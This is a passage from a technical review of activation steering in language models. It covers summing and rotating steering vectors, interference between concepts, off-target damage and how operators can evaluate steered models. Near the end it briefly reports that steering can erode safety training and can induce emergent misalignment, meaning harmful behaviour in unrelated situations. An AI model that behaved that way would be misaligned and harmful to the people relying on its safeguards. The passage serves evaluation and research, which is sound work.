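Adding vectors also changes the total length. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) used summed vectors as a baseline and gave each behaviour a strength of 3, which had worked well for single behaviours. The sum of two equally long vectors at right angles is about 1.4 times as long as either, and the sum of three is about 1.7 times as long. So even when the behaviours don't overlap, the summed vector is longer than any that was tested, and Hewitt's first experiment shows that length alone can change the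 result.

Published results on combining vectors are mixed. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) merged vectors in eight ways, including weighted and unweighted sums and averages, and added the result at one layer. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) describes summing vectors for safety-related concepts as largely unsuccessful. *SYNC* (2026) reports that adding each vector at a different layer worked better because the behaviours then disturbed each other's activations less.

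The two papers disagree somewhat about how well vectors from the preference method BiPO combine. *SYNC* reports that summing them preserves several behaviours and even improves individual scores, while *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* calls BiPO's combination of wealth-seeking and power-seeking only partly successful. Those two behaviours are also closely related, which makes them easy to combine. Another method, BILLY, averages persona vectors instead of summing them, which keeps the combined vector from becoming too long but halves the usual strength of each vector when two unrelated personas are combined.

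*ORBIT* replaces addition with rotation, extending Angular Steering to several traits. Angular Steering turns an activation towards or away from the concept's direction while keeping its length fixed. If the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), turning the activation to 45 degrees from the direction gives about (3.5, 3.5), and turning it to 90 degrees gives (0, 5), which contains none of the concept. The steering strength is now an angle, which reaches a natural limit when the activation lies exactly along the direction. Stronger steering therefore doesn't make the activation longer, but later layers can still respond to the angle in complicated ways.

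LinEAS avoids simple addition too, but its combined maps seldom produced both requested topics in one sentence. Language models can do better on easier combinations, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* reports steering several concepts at once.

In image models, Kwon and colleagues could combine changes to different attributes of a face by adding them together, and RASteer removed up to three cartoon characters at once with little loss of effect on any one. Removals may be easier to combine than additions because the gated rule subtracts little from an image patch whose representation does not point towards an unwanted character. But overlapping concepts interfere with each other in image models, as they do in language models. For example, removing Sonic also damaged Snoopy. Hewitt tested only language models, so it is unknown whether one vector could produce four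 unrelated pictures.

### Effects outside the target

Interference would occur even if every concept were a straight direction, because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, three independent concepts in a plane. The best arrangement places them 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5. Steering by 1 unit towards one concept then moves the model 0.5 units away from each of the others.

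Models can tolerate such crowding because few concepts are active at a time. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) cites a classical result that about k · log(m/k) neurons can store m features when at most k are active at once. For a million features with at most 100 active, that is about 920 neurons, up to a constant factor. The result assumes a nonlinear method for reading the features, so the paper separates the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear method can read them.

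The examples used to compute a vector can add to the problem. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that a vector estimated from a limited set of examples may also contain other factors that happen to occur in them. If most of the cheerful sentences in a collection are also short, the cheerfulness vector will make answers shorter.

Feng and colleagues found that a steered activation contains some entries that help the model and others that harm it. They steered one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested the model on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.5 per cent correctly, and two existing methods that steer whole heads raised this to 71.6 and 73.7 per cent. Steering just one of the head's 128 entries gave 74.5 per cent. Steering four helpful entries did better still, but adding two harmful entries to those four lowered the score. The single entry was the best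 of about 32 they tried, so its lead over whole-head steering may be partly luck. The finding that entries differ in their effects is more secure, because they also saw it in other heads and in feed-forward layers.

AUSteer, a method from Feng and colleagues, steers at most 100 activation entries. It compares pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each entry is higher for the good one. If an entry is higher in 90 per cent of the pairs and the overall strength is 0.5, the method increases it by 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent, so 2 becomes 2.9. Feng and colleagues report better results than with whole-block steering on reasoning, mathematics and open-ended writing. However, the rule makes negative entries more negative, so −2 becomes −2.9, which is further from the good examples.

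Chen and Arditi's experiment on newly learned facts and Raj's results on school mathematics, discussed earlier, showed losses of knowledge and reasoning. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* says that steering often degrades performance substantially, and that many papers don't measure the loss or measure it in ways that understate it. Steering can also undermine safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) connects steering with emergent misalignment, in which a narrow change to a model leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

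*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and checking how well the steered model predicts existing high-quality text. This use of perplexity avoids the fault that Macocco and colleagues found, because a model that expects "carrot" after every word will predict such text badly.

A benchmark result at one strength would still miss a vector like Hewitt's. An operator needs to test the whole range of strengths users can select, with a judge that scores unrelated behaviours as well as the target, and to test each combination of vectors separately. Multi-step mathematics problems would reveal damage to reasoning that a multiple-choice test can miss, and harmful requests would show whether the model still refuses them. Random vectors of the same length are a useful control, because any damage they also cause comes from the size of the push,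 not its direction. Few results are comparable at present because, as *SteeringControl* (2025) observes, studies differ in their datasets, how they compute the direction, and even how they define the behaviour.
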